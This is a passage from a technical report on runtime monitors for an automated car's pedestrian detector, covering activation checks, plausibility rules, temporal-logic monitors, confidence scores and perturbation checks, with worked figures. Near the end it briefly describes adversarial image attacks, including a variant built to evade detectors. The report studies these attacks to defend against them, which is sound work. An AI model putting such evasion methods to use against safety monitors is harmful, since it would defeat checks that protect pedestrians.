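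These monitors only examine objects the detector has reported, so they cannot raise an alarm about a person it has missed. In 2024, Yatbaz and colleagues addressed missed objects in two lidar object detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint. Their monitor reads activations from early, middle and late layers of the part of the network that processes the whole scene. According to Schotschneider and colleagues, earlier layers revealed errors better than the final one. A plausible explanation is that a faint object leaves a trace in the early layers, but later layers suppress it, so the detector does not report the object.

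In the running example, such an alarm would come closest to meeting the requirement on missed pedestrians. However, it would not show where the missed person is, and braking partially for every flagged frame would be dangerous. The car could instead use the alarm to lower its threshold for acting on a radar echo. Applying the method to a camera detector would require new tests because lidar data, unlike camera images, is sparse and measures distance directly.

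Many newer detectors use transformers, networks in which each part of the image can directly influence every other part. On/off patterns suit transformers less well because their activation functions often let small negative values through, so zero does not naturally separate "on" from "off". Boxes do not depend on the activation function. Some transformer detectors also compute one list of numbers per candidate object, and an engineer could fit boxes to these lists as Wu and colleagues did.

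There is less evidence for transformers. Yahiaoui and colleagues report that their box scores remain competitive on two transformer networks, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, but both are image classifiers. Wu and colleagues note that VOS is less effective in transformer-based detectors. The results for Faster R-CNN are therefore a reason to try the method on a transformer-based detector, but they can't be used to estimate how well it will work there.

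### Choosing the layer, neurons and threshold

Most early monitors watch a layer near the output. Their designers assumed that this layer represents whole objects, while layers near the input respond to edges and colours. Yahiaoui and colleagues tested this choice on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Their unfamiliar images included "far" ones, such as house numbers and textures, which differ clearly from the training images, and "near" ones, which are similar photographs of other objects.

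The table gives the probability, in per cent, that an unfamiliar image scores higher than a familiar one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Watched layers | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer only | 92.5 | 90.0 | 83.5 | 79.6 |
| Plus two convolutional layers | 94.5 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| Plus four convolutional layers | 95.5 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 76.2 |

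Adding layers to the monitor helped with far images in both datasets. For near images, it made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and reduced performance on CIFAR-100. The paper's explanation is that near images have the same edges and textures as the training images, so the added layers contribute mostly noise. For the pedestrian detector, this suggests watching several layers to recognise a flooded street but only the last one to recognise someone on an unfamiliar kind of scooter. Earlier layers worked better for missed objects in the lidar results, so no single layer suits every fault in the requirements table.

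The results also depend on which numbers the monitor records. When it recorded only the share of positions above zero, it had the best result for far images on CIFAR-10, 95.8%, and the worst for near images on CIFAR-100, 72.1%. Yahiaoui and colleagues call the combination of all their measures the most robust choice. It is a reasonable compromise, although it did not have the best result in every comparison.

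Watching more neurons makes a monitor more likely to raise an alarm on both unusual and ordinary inputs. Cheng and colleagues choose neurons by calculating how much the score for a class changes when a neuron's value changes slightly. For the last hidden layer, this is usually the weight that connects the neuron to the class. Another option, described in their tutorial, is to watch only neurons that are always on or always off for a class. A neuron that switches on for half of all pedestrians adds little to an on/off monitor.

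Both γ and the size of the boxes act as thresholds. Cheng and colleagues test increasing values of γ on labelled images kept out of training, until the network is likely to be wrong when a pattern is unknown. For video, the engineer can calibrate any activation score on separate drives, as described for the input monitors. With labels, the engineer can choose the threshold by the share of the detector's actual errors that the monitor catches, as well as by how many familiar images it accepts.

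Results vary between datasets partly because the number of training images per class differs. By default, Yahiaoui and colleagues set the number of clusters for each class to the square root of its number of training images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, which gives about 70 clusters, and CIFAR-100 has 500, which gives about 22. More clusters improved detection on CIFAR-10 but slightly worsened it for near images on CIFAR-100, where each box was built from too few images to give reliable limits. Henzinger and colleagues had the same problem with traffic signs. They had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, so they used fewer clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

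A monitor's test result also depends on the kind of error tested. Wu et al. and Yahiaoui et al. tested for unfamiliar objects, whereas the 2018 study of on/off patterns counted wrong answers on familiar data. Ferreira et al. advise testing a monitor against every threat that the safety analysis identifies, because it may detect some better than others. A good result on unfamiliar objects is no evidence that the monitor will catch errors on familiar ones, such as the man in the grey jacket.

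### Activation checks for hardware faults

A bit flip can change activations far more than any street scene does, so simpler checks can detect the worst cases. The engineer records each layer's smallest and largest activations on fault-free data, adds a wide margin and has the monitor check every value against these limits.

In the earlier example, a bit flip changes a weight from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10^38. If the incoming activation is 0.8, the product is about 1.4 × 10^38. No training image produced a value above 12 in this layer, so a limit of 100 catches the fault and leaves plenty of room for unusual scenes. The margin is needed because the requirements table allows only one false alarm in 1,000 hours for memory faults, or one in 108 million frames. If the limit were the largest value in 100,000 independent training frames, a single neuron would exceed it about once an hour.

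The monitor can also clip the value, which means replacing it with the limit or zero. If the correct activation was 1.2, a clipped value of 12 or 0 is still wrong, but it no longer overwhelms the others in the next layer, so the detector may still find the pedestrian in that frame. But clipping without an alarm would leave the damaged weight in memory.

Two details of computer arithmetic can defeat the check:

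- A product beyond about 3.4 × 10^38 becomes infinity, and subtracting one infinity from another gives a special value called "not a number". Any test of whether this value is above or below a limit returns "false", so a program that alarms when a value is above 100 will miss it. The program should alarm unless the value lies between the limits.
- A weight of −0.5 can become −1.7 × 10^38. ReLU then turns the huge negative sum into zero, which is a normal activation. The monitor therefore has to check the sum before ReLU.

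Range limits detect only a small share of all possible flips. A weight of 0.5 occupies 32 bits, eight of which form the exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit produces the enormous value above, and flipping the lowest doubles the weight to 1. Flipping any of the other six exponent bits makes the weight smaller, by a factor between 4 and about 2 × 10^19. Flipping one of the remaining 24 bits changes the weight's sign or alters its size by at most half. So only one of the 32 flips is certain to push the activation past a wide limit whenever the neuron's input isn't close to zero.

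Diagnostic coverage can differ from this 3% because it counts only dangerous faults, and many of the other flips hardly affect the output. To estimate coverage, an engineer has to inject flips, keep those that cause a dangerous error and count how many of these raise an alarm. The result also depends on how the computer stores the weights. In-car computers often use 8-bit whole numbers, where a flip changes a weight by at most 128 of its 256 steps, so the activations may stay within their limits even when the boxes are wrong.

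Geissler and colleagues look for subtler changes using quantiles of the activations. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the numbers lies. The median, for example, has half the numbers below it. A fault that shifts many activations moderately can move the median without changing the maximum, so a range check would miss it. Decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no comparisons, then classify the deviations. One branch might check whether the median in layer 3 is above 0.4, and then whether the largest value in layer 7 is below 20. An engineer can read the tree to see which comparison caused an alarm.

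Schotschneider and colleagues list two object detectors, YOLOv3 and RetinaNet, and two classifiers, ResNet-50 and AlexNet, as the networks tested. The best results, mentioned earlier, are impressive for a check that needs so little computation.

Those results do not show whether the monitor would raise few enough false alarms for use in a car, because precision depends on how common errors are in the test. If half of the tested frames had contained an error, the reported 96% precision and 98% recall would correspond to false alarms on about 4% of the other frames. In normal driving, where memory faults are extremely rare, that rate would produce about 4,400 false alarms an hour at 30 frames per second, and almost all alarms would be false.

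An engineer can still use such a sensitive check to trigger a more certain one. After an alarm, the computer could compare a checksum of the weights with the stored value. For 50 million weights of four bytes each, this takes about 20 milliseconds at 10 gigabytes per second. If the checksums differ, the weights are damaged, and the car can discard the boxes and reload the weights. If they match, the cause may be a damaged frame, an unfamiliar scene or a brief processor fault, and reloading the weights would not help.

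## Checking whether the output is plausible

A damaged frame, an unfamiliar street and a corrupted weight can all lead the detector to report something impossible, such as a pedestrian six metres tall. Plausibility checks look for such errors, whatever their cause, by comparing the boxes, classes and scores with physical limits, known rules and neighbouring outputs. Most need only the detector's output, so they can also be used when the supplier gives no access to the hidden layers.

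### Limits within one frame

The simplest rules concern format. Every box should have finite coordinates inside the image, a left edge to the left of its right edge, a score between 0 and 1, and a class from the detector's list. A correct program never breaks these rules, so an alarm almost always indicates a software or hardware fault.

Similarly, if two pedestrian boxes overlap by more than post-processing allows, say 50%, post-processing has failed. A stricter limit would also reject correct detections of people, because people walking arm in arm overlap in the image. A limit on the number of boxes can catch bit flips that fill an image with false detections.

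The size rule uses the geometry of the camera. An object of height H at distance Z appears in the image with a height of

h = f × H / Z

pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a person 1.7 metres tall at 20 metres is 85 pixels tall. A 300-pixel box at that distance implies a height of 300 × 20 / 1,000 = 6 metres, so the monitor raises an alarm.

The monitor needs the distance for this calculation. Radar can supply it, but the picture also contains an estimate, because the feet of a nearer person appear lower in the image. On a flat road,

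Z = f × c / y,

where c is the camera's height above the road and y is the number of pixels between the horizon and the bottom of the box. With the camera at 1.4 metres and the feet 70 pixels below the horizon, Z is 20 metres.

This estimate is sensitive to the car's movements. If braking tips the camera down by one degree, the picture shifts up by about 17 pixels. A monitor that assumes a fixed horizon then places the same person at 26 metres and calculates a height of 2.2 metres. With limits of 0.5 and 2.5 metres, the monitor would accept this person despite the error and still reject the six-metre pedestrian. It can use the same geometry to flag a box that floats above the horizon, although a person on a footbridge or a steep hill can also appear there.

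### Limits on change between frames

To compare frames, the monitor needs a tracker, a program that predicts where each object will appear next and matches it with the nearest new box. If a tracked person moves 3 metres in the 33 milliseconds between frames, the implied speed is about 90 metres per second, far above the 12 or so that the fastest sprinters reach.

Small errors in a box can produce impossible speeds too. At 40 metres, moving the bottom of the box by one pixel changes the estimated distance by 1.2 metres, which looks like a speed of 35 metres per second. Measuring over ten frames reduces this to 3.5 metres per second, but a real 3-metre jump then averages only 9 metres per second and passes the check. Sideways positions are more precise, since one pixel at 40 metres is only 4 centimetres, so the monitor can check sideways jumps from frame to frame and allow larger changes in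 distance. It also has to subtract the car's own motion.

Flickering means the detector finds an object, misses it and finds it again. If the detector misses each visible person in 7% of frames, and the misses are independent, it loses each person for a single frame about 1.8 times a second. An alarm for every gap would be justified but useless, because the tracker can bridge a single missing frame. The monitor could instead raise an alarm when several gaps occur within a second.

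The engineer has to measure the normal amount of flicker before setting such a limit. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) does this on labelled video by comparing adjacent frames. If two people appear in both frames and the detector loses one in the second, the consistency score is 0.5. According to the paper, a more accurate detector is not necessarily more consistent.

A change in an object's class can matter as much as a missing box. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) cites the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. Several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the software did not settle on one class and so could not predict the pedestrian's path. The paper proposes that every new object should receive a class within one second and keep it until the object disappears. In a short sequence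 from the KITTI driving dataset, a detector broke this rule by reclassifying a cyclist as a pedestrian. A looser version of the rule requires the right class in four frames out of five.

Another common rule rejects objects that appear only briefly. *Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* (2021) discards any sequence of detections shorter than five frames as probably false. A car applying this rule while driving would have to wait 133 milliseconds after first detecting a new person before accepting the detection, and at 50 km/h it would travel almost 2 metres in that time.

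*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested a monitor that compares a driving model's planned path with its written reasoning. Waiting for two consecutive violations before raising an alarm, instead of one, increased the share of justified alarms from 58% to 88% but reduced the share of inconsistencies detected from 88% to 60%. The test contained only 25 inconsistent cases.

### Model assertions

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) turns such rules into short programs that run after the network. Each program, called a model assertion, takes the network's recent inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, such as the number of objects that flickered. A score of 0 means that the assertion detected no problem.

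For rules about time, the developer specifies how to identify each object, which of its attributes should not change (such as its class), and a duration T. The software then generates the checks. By default, an object may appear or disappear only once within T seconds, so one that appears, vanishes and returns within that time breaks the rule.

The researchers tested three assertions on video of a street at night, using SSD, a single-stage network trained on still photographs, to detect vehicles. For each assertion, they picked 50 alarms at random and checked by hand whether the detector had made an error.

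| Assertion | What triggers it | Alarms with a detector error |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | A vehicle vanishes briefly | 96% |
| Appear | A vehicle is present only briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three boxes overlap heavily | 100% |

Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code, including shared helper functions. These are good results for so little work, although even when 50 out of 50 alarms were correct, the true share of correct alarms could be about 94%. The table gives no detection rate because the researchers did not count the errors that raised no alarm.

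Some of the errors had higher confidence scores than about 94% of all boxes. A monitor that flagged only low scores would have missed them, so assertions add information that the scores lack.

Rules about flicker also need enough frames per second. Kang and colleagues could not use theirs on nuScenes, a driving dataset that has only two labelled frames per second. An engineer testing the pedestrian detector needs recordings at the full 30 frames per second.

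The alarms can also help improve the detector. When a vehicle vanishes for one frame, its positions before and after the gap suggest where the missing box should be. The team retrained SSD on 1,000 frames with labels corrected this way. Of these frames, 750 had triggered the flicker assertion. The detector's mean average precision rose from 34.4% to 49.9% without any new human labels.

### Limits learned from labelled images

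*Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) derives limits from the labels in KITTI instead of choosing them by hand. The method divides each image into 54 regions, nine across and six down. For each class and region, it records the smallest and largest object centred there.

In operation, the monitor looks up the region and class of each detected object. It raises a location alarm if the training labels contain no object of that class in that region, and a size alarm if the object's size is outside the recorded range. In one example, the detector labelled a traffic light as a van, and the monitor raised an alarm because the training labels contained no van that small in that region.

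A separate check finds changes in an object's predicted class. Ordinary trackers match only objects of the same class, so if the prediction changes from truck to tram, they record that one object vanished and another appeared. Chen and colleagues made the tracker ignore classes while matching and compared the classes afterwards.

They first tested the monitor by altering correct labels at random and counting how many of these injected errors it found. They then ran it on the output of a Faster R-CNN detector in five recorded scenes and checked the alarms by hand. The last column of the table gives the totals for the five scenes.

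| Check | Injected errors found | False alarms in that test | Correct alarms on detector output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 27 of 34 (79%) | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Size | 47 of 50 (94%) | 6 | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| Disappearance | 109 of 112 (97%) | 10 | 486 of 565 (86%) |
| Class change | 180 of 180 (100%) | 2 | 153 of 167 (92%) |

The high detection rates apply only to the injected errors. A randomly moved box is often easier to recognise as wrong than a real detector's mistake. The second test again does not measure errors that raised no alarm. The paper attributes the weaker location results to a lack of variety in the eleven scenes that supplied the limits. A pedestrian detector would have the same problem in a region where nobody stood during data collection.

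The monitor averaged 39 to 72 milliseconds per frame, depending on the scene, and took 155 milliseconds at worst. That is too slow for the running example. The tracker accounted for most of the time, so Chen and colleagues suggest a simpler one, or a time limit after which the monitor stops processing a frame.

*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) describes a learned alternative by Keser and colleagues. Their method checks a camera detector's bounding boxes using human-readable concepts, again without access to the detector's hidden layers.

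### From a sentence to a formula

Writing a separate program for each rule leads to more mistakes as the number of rules grows. Engineers can instead write the rules in temporal logic, the notation He and colleagues used for the blocked lens, and evaluate them with a single tool.

Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, present such a tool for object detectors. One of their rules is that an object detected with high confidence, away from the edges of the image, must also have been there in the previous frame. In simplified notation, for every frame t:

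∀a in frame t: (P(a) > 0.8 ∧ inside(a)) ⇒ ∃b in frame t−1: (b = a ∧ P(b) > 0.7)

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". P is the confidence score, and b = a means that the tracker gave both boxes the same number.

Suppose the detector finds person 7 in frames 1 and 2, misses them in frame 3 and finds them again in frame 4, always with a score of 0.9. PerceMon keeps the last two frames in memory and evaluates the formula for each new one:

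- In frame 2, person 7 was also in frame 1, so the rule holds.
- In frame 3, there is no box for person 7, so there is nothing to check and the rule holds.
- In frame 4, person 7 is back but was absent from frame 3, so the monitor raises an alarm.

The rule raises an alarm only when the detector finds the person again, so if that never happens, there is no alarm. It would also raise an alarm for anyone who steps out from behind a van. To catch the disappearance in frame 3, the engineer has to reverse the rule and require every confident detection in frame t−1 to have a match in frame t.

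Another rule requires an object's boxes in successive frames to overlap by at least 30%. As printed, its formula only requires the previous frame to contain some object for which "if it is the same object, the boxes overlap". Any different object meets this condition, because the "if" part is false. With two tracked people in view, the rule would never raise an alarm. Replacing "if" with "and" corrects this, but then every new object breaks the rule.

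Even the corrected rule needs adjusting for turns. When the car turns at 20 degrees per second, the image shifts by about 12 pixels per frame. A person 78 metres away is only about 9 pixels wide, so their boxes in consecutive frames would not overlap unless the monitor compensated for the turn.

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran PerceMon with the CARLA driving simulator, in scenes with a cyclist on a dark road and a partly hidden pedestrian. They measured only computing time. Each rule took about 7 microseconds with two objects and 0.5 to 0.6 milliseconds with ten, which is less than 2% of the time between frames. But computing time rose about 30-fold from five objects to ten, so an engineer should also measure it in crowded scenes.

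Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe a tool that returns a number instead of "satisfied" or "violated". The number, called robustness, measures how far the signal is from breaking the rule. Take the sentence "the person's speed has stayed below 12 metres per second in this frame and the two before it". In signal temporal logic, which compares measured values with limits, this becomes

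H[0,2](v < 12).

RTAMT subtracts each speed from 12 and keeps the smallest result in the three-frame window.

| Frame | Speed v (m/s) | 12 − v | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 90.0 | −78.0 | −78.0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 10.2 | −78.0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 10.4 | −78.0 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 10.3 | 10.2 |

The monitor raises an alarm when the robustness is negative, as it is here in frames 3 to 5. If the robustness falls slowly towards zero, a fault may be getting worse even though the output still satisfies the rule.

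Some rules refer to the future, for example "if a person disappears, the detector finds them again within five frames". RTAMT rewrites such rules to use only past data, which here delays the verdict by five frames. That delay is too long for the running example. If the fault begins just after a frame, the verdict comes 200 milliseconds later. The network adds 30 milliseconds and the brakes add 200, so the total is 430, over the limit of 400. A window of three frames would reduce the total to 363.

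RTAMT can also report when a rule holds only because its condition never occurred. "Every detected person moves slower than 12 metres per second" is true of any frame without detections, including one in which the detector missed everyone. An engineer who counts these frames as successes will overestimate the detector's performance.

More expressive notations are harder to evaluate fast enough at runtime. Hekmatnejad and colleagues designed a richer logic for positions, regions and time, but evaluated it on recordings after the drive. They used it to find inconsistent labels in public driving datasets.

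All these tools need boxes, classes or measurements, and extracting these from images usually takes another network. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead apply temporal rules directly to the lists of numbers that a trained network uses to represent each image. Their monitor's verdicts closely matched the true outcomes in robot manipulation tasks, but those tests do not cover street traffic.

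### Confidence scores and disagreement

A confidence check raises an alarm when the network's scores suggest that its answer is doubtful. The simplest version does this when the highest softmax score falls below a threshold. For example, if a box has raw scores of 6 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "background", softmax turns them into 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%.

Temperature scaling makes the result less extreme by dividing the raw scores by a number T before applying softmax. With T = 3, the same box gets 69%, 18% and 13%. Cheng and colleagues tried this on the digit network that had scored so many pictures of clothing above 95%. With T = 3 and a threshold of 60%, the check rejected much of the clothing without losing performance on digits. The ODIN method also alters the input slightly in the direction that raises the top score, because this tends to raise the score more for familiar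 inputs. This requires a second run of the network.

Entropy uses all the class probabilities p_i:

H = −Σ p_i × log p_i.

It is 0.13 in the example and would reach its maximum, 1.10, if the three classes were equally probable. Softmax and entropy both ignore the overall level of the raw scores. Raw scores of 1, −3 and −4 give exactly the same percentages as 6, 2 and 1, although the network responded much more weakly. The energy score keeps this information:

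E = −log Σ e^(x_i).

The energy is −6.0 for the strong response and −1.0 for the weak one, so an alarm for high energy can separate them. Many detectors score each class independently instead of using softmax, and the engineer has to adapt these formulas for them.

Other checks compare several outputs for the same frame. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on during operation, runs the network N times and measures how much the scores vary. If five runs give a person scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.20, 0.95 and 0.30, the average is 0.64 and the standard deviation is 0.32. Another person might score between 0.62 and 0.66 in every run, with the same average but a standard deviation of only 0.01.

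An ensemble uses M networks, usually trained from different random starting weights, and measures their disagreement in the same way.

| Check | Quantity | Network runs per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | max p_i | 1 |
| Entropy | −Σ p_i × log p_i | 1 |
| Energy score | −log Σ e^(x_i) | 1 |
| ODIN | Highest softmax score after scaling by T | 2, plus a gradient calculation |
| Monte Carlo dropout | (1/N) × Σ (p_n − p̄)² | N, often 10 to 50 |
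| Ensemble | (1/M) × Σ (p_m − p̄)² | M, often 5 |

In the last two rows, p_n and p_m are the pedestrian scores from the separate runs and p̄ is their average. At 30 milliseconds per run, 20 dropout runs would take 600 milliseconds. If dropout affects only the last layers and these take 1 millisecond, the computer can run the earlier layers once, reuse their results and finish in 49 milliseconds, which is still too slow for every frame. An ensemble of five networks needs five times the computing power to process frames at the same rate as one network.

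An ensemble can reveal a person whom the main detector missed if another member finds them. But the members are often trained on the same data. If that data contained nobody in a wheelchair, all of them may miss a person in a wheelchair, and their agreement would be misleading.

Confidence scores would be easier to use if a score of 90% meant the detector was right nine times out of ten. Engineers can adjust the scores to achieve this on a test set, but Chen and colleagues point out that this is hard to guarantee on the road, because nobody knows the distribution of real driving, which may differ from one driver to the next.

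*Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of several networks that can withhold its prediction. For each image, a separate network estimates the probability that the first classifier is correct. If the estimate is above 0.9, the system uses the first classifier's prediction. Otherwise it passes the image to a second classifier, trained on the images that the first stage rejected, and then, if necessary, to a third. If no estimate is high enough, the system withholds its prediction and calls for a safety measure, such as driving more slowly.

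The authors tested the system on 12,630 images of German road signs:

| | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Three classifiers that can withhold | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |

If the third classifier had answered anyway, it would have been wrong on 88% of the images on which the system withheld an answer. In this report's terms, the first stage alone detected 85% of the first classifier's errors, with a false alarm rate of 16%.

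The classifier was very weak to begin with, however, since good networks classify over 99% of these signs correctly. A strong classifier's few errors may be harder to recognise. A pedestrian detector that withheld its output in 28% of frames would also leave the car relying on its fallback for much of the journey.

### Missed people and real events that look impossible

A plausibility rule needs an output to check. If the detector misses a person in every frame, the rule has no box to check for wrong size, jumps or flicker. *TRIM* (2026) notes that confidence has the same limitation, because a missed object may leave no candidate box and therefore no score.

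A detector's average error rate does not show how many of its errors a flicker rule would catch. One detector might miss everyone in a random 7% of frames, while another might miss the same 7% of people in every frame. A flicker rule would catch most of the first detector's errors and none of the second's.

Real detectors have both kinds of error. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, expect misses to persist, as Salay and colleagues did for unusual-looking cars, and show how this affects a tracker. In their example, a tracker gives a real car a 99.9% probability of existing, and then the detector misses the car three times in a row. Under the usual assumption that misses are independent, here with a probability of 5%, the estimate falls to 11% and the tracker would discard the car. If misses are modelled as persistent, the estimate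 falls only to 87.5%.

Even a better tracker can't recover an object that was never detected. *Animal Detection in Man-made Environments* (2019) tried to use tracking to recover animals the detector had missed. This helped mostly when the detector had found the animal in at least one frame and then lost it, which seldom happened. Tracking hardly raised the number of animals found, and it lowered precision because the tracker also followed false detections.

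*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) adds hypothetical objects to the scene to find where a missed object would change the car's next action. A reference detector then re-examines those parts of the image, along with the detections on which the current action depends. If the action changes, the process repeats. Three rounds were enough for every braking frame in the tests. The method saves computing time, but it cannot find a person whom the reference detector also misses. Independent evidence has to come from another sensor, such as a second camera, lidar or radar, which *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* uses to test predicted vehicles.

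Plausibility rules also accept errors that look normal. If a detector mistakes a life-size photograph on a bus shelter for a real person, the detection has a sensible height, stays in one place and never changes class. False detections caused by a stuck memory bit can be just as steady.

But some real events break the rules. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an overturned truck, a familiar object in an unfamiliar position. The table lists similar cases for the pedestrian detector.

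| Rule | Real event that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Height between 0.5 and 2.5 metres | Person lying on the road; child on an adult's shoulders |
| Feet below the horizon | Person on a steep hill |
| Little overlap between boxes | Parent carrying a child |
| Present in the previous frame | Person stepping out from behind a van |
| No sudden disappearance | Person walking behind a parked lorry |
| Constant class | Cyclist falling off or dismounting |
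| Speed below 12 metres per second | Person on an electric scooter or thrown by a collision |

Many of these people are in more danger than an ordinary pedestrian. The requirements table allows the car to wrongly withhold braking in one of every 1,000 genuine emergencies. If one emergency in 200 involved someone lying on the road, a monitor that deleted every box less than 0.5 metres tall could make the car fail to brake five times as often as the limit allows. Breaking a format rule is a good reason to discard a box, but an unusual height or movement should only prompt a further check.

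## Checking the output against the input and a second sensor

The plausibility rules use only the detector's output, so they accept errors that look normal and miss people the detector never reports. A monitor can gather more evidence by comparing the output with the input frame or with measurements from another sensor.

### Does the output follow the input?

The output should change when, and only when, a change in the input justifies it. A monitor can measure changes in the input with the average pixel difference or optical flow, as described for frozen cameras. It can measure changes in the output by counting the boxes that appear, vanish or move further than the car's own motion explains. Each combination of changed or unchanged input and output has a harmless explanation and a worrying one.

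| Input | Output | Harmless explanation | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | The car or a person has moved | Memory fault that adds or removes boxes as the scene changes |
| Changed | Unchanged | Empty road | Detector has stopped and other software rereads its last result |
| Unchanged | Changed | Noise pushes a doubtful score across the threshold | Processor fault, or a program that mixes data from two frames |
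| Unchanged | Unchanged | Parked car, still scene | Frozen camera |

A constant output over a changing scene is especially hard to interpret. On an empty country road, the detector may correctly report nothing for ten minutes, or 18,000 frames. If the detector has crashed and the braking software keeps rereading an old, empty list of boxes, the output looks the same. An alarm after ten seconds without change would catch the crash, but it would also go off whenever the road stayed empty that long.

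A stuck list that contains a person is easier to recognise. With the camera described earlier, a person 1.7 metres tall and 40 metres away appears about 43 pixels tall. If the person stands still while the car approaches at 50 km/h, after one second they would be 26 metres away and appear 65 pixels tall. If the box stays at 43 pixels, either the person is moving ahead at the car's speed, perhaps on a scooter, or the output is stuck.

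When the detector returns an empty list, the monitor can examine the candidate scores before post-processing discards them. Sensor noise changes these scores slightly in every frame, even on an empty road. If the pixels change but thousands of scores repeat exactly, the detector has almost certainly stopped. An engineer without access to the scores can occasionally send the detector a stored picture of a pedestrian and check that it returns the expected box. For a detector that runs 30 times per second, one test per second uses one run in 30. The test confirms that the detector still works, but not that it can recognise the people on today's road.

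A monitor can also run the network twice on the same frame. A network with fixed weights should give the same answer both times, apart from tiny rounding differences on some graphics processors. A larger difference points to a brief hardware fault. This test would miss a permanently damaged weight, because the network would give the same wrong answer both times.

### Changing the image slightly

A perturbation check makes a small change to the image and measures the effect:

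1. Run the network on the original frame.
2. Make a copy with a change that should not matter, such as stronger compression, a light blur or a shift of a few pixels.
3. Run the network on the copy.
4. Compare the two outputs and raise an alarm if they differ by more than a threshold.

The method assumes that small changes to the input usually leave correct answers unchanged but alter many wrong ones. This assumption is most plausible for deliberate manipulation, because an attacker's pattern often depends on exact pixel values, which compression or blur changes.

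For class probabilities, a common measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ p_i × log(p_i / q_i),

where p_i is the original probability of class i and q_i is its probability after the change. Suppose the detector first gives 90% for "pedestrian", 8% for "cyclist" and 2% for "background". If compression changes these to 85%, 12% and 3%, the divergence is about 0.01. If it changes them to 30%, 10% and 60%, the divergence is about 0.90, and a threshold of 0.1 would flag the detection.

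Schotschneider and colleagues describe a 2021 monitor that applies this measure to image classifiers. They report that it withstood tests with digital and physical manipulation, but they give no detection or false alarm rates. They also describe a monitor that calculates a robustness radius, the size of change to an image within which the network's classification provably stays the same. Manipulated images had much smaller radii than correctly classified ones. However, those tests used handwritten digits and tiny photographs, and such proofs require a lot of computation for large networks.

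The monitor for a pedestrian detector also needs to compare box positions. If it shifts the image 8 pixels to the right, every box should move the same distance in the same direction. The monitor moves the new boxes back and measures their overlap with the originals. Small boxes need a looser limit because, for a distant person 9 pixels wide, a sideways error of 2 pixels reduces the overlap to 64%.

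Blur can also hide a distant person entirely. The detector's output should then change, so an alarm about the original detection is false. The check misses errors that persist in the altered copy. For example, a detector that classifies a life-size photograph as a person will probably do so after compression too. If the detector misses someone in the original but finds them in the altered copy, the disagreement is useful, but it doesn't show which output is correct.

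The main drawback is computing time. At 30 milliseconds per run, one altered copy doubles the total to 60 milliseconds, and four copies raise it to 150. Ferreira and colleagues consider the extra runs a serious limitation for systems with tight time or power limits. Checking only the area around a person for whom the car is about to brake would reduce the computing time. A crop of 320 by 320 pixels contains about a tenth of a one-megapixel frame, so a run might take roughly 3 milliseconds. This would help with false detections but would not search the rest of the frame for missed people.

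### Comparing edges in the image and the output

A person's outline should appear in the camera image, in the depth map, which estimates distances, and in the segmentation map, which labels every pixel with a class. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this to detect manipulated images, with a network that produces both maps from one camera image.

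The monitor finds edges in the image, the depth map and the segmentation map. An edge is a difference in colour between neighbouring pixels in the image, a jump in inverse distance in the depth map, and a boundary between two classes in the segmentation map. The monitor then compares the three sets of edges in pairs, using a standard measure of structural similarity, and raises an alarm if at least two of the three similarities fall below their thresholds.

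Even in unaltered images, the edges don't match perfectly, because shadows and painted road markings create image edges without any change in depth. The average similarity on these images was 0.21 between image and segmentation, 0.36 between image and depth, and 0.44 between depth and segmentation, where 1 means identical. The researchers therefore set the thresholds from unaltered images, allowing false alarms on 5% of them. They also trained the network to make its edges agree better, which improved detection.

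The test images came from KITTI and Cityscapes and were altered with random noise and several attacks. FGSM changes every pixel in one step, in the direction that most increases the network's error. PGD takes many smaller steps, and O-PGD is a variant designed to evade detectors as well as fool the network. The table shows the percentage of altered images that raised an alarm. The strengths appear to be average pixel changes on a scale of 0 to 255.

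| Alteration | KITTI, strength 4 | KITTI, strength 8 | KITTI, strength 16 | Cityscapes, strength 4 | Cityscapes, strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 49 | 96 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Isolated black and white pixels | 6 | 12 | 99 | 11 | 65 |
| FGSM | 42 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| PGD | 31 | 71 | 96 | 85 | 100 |
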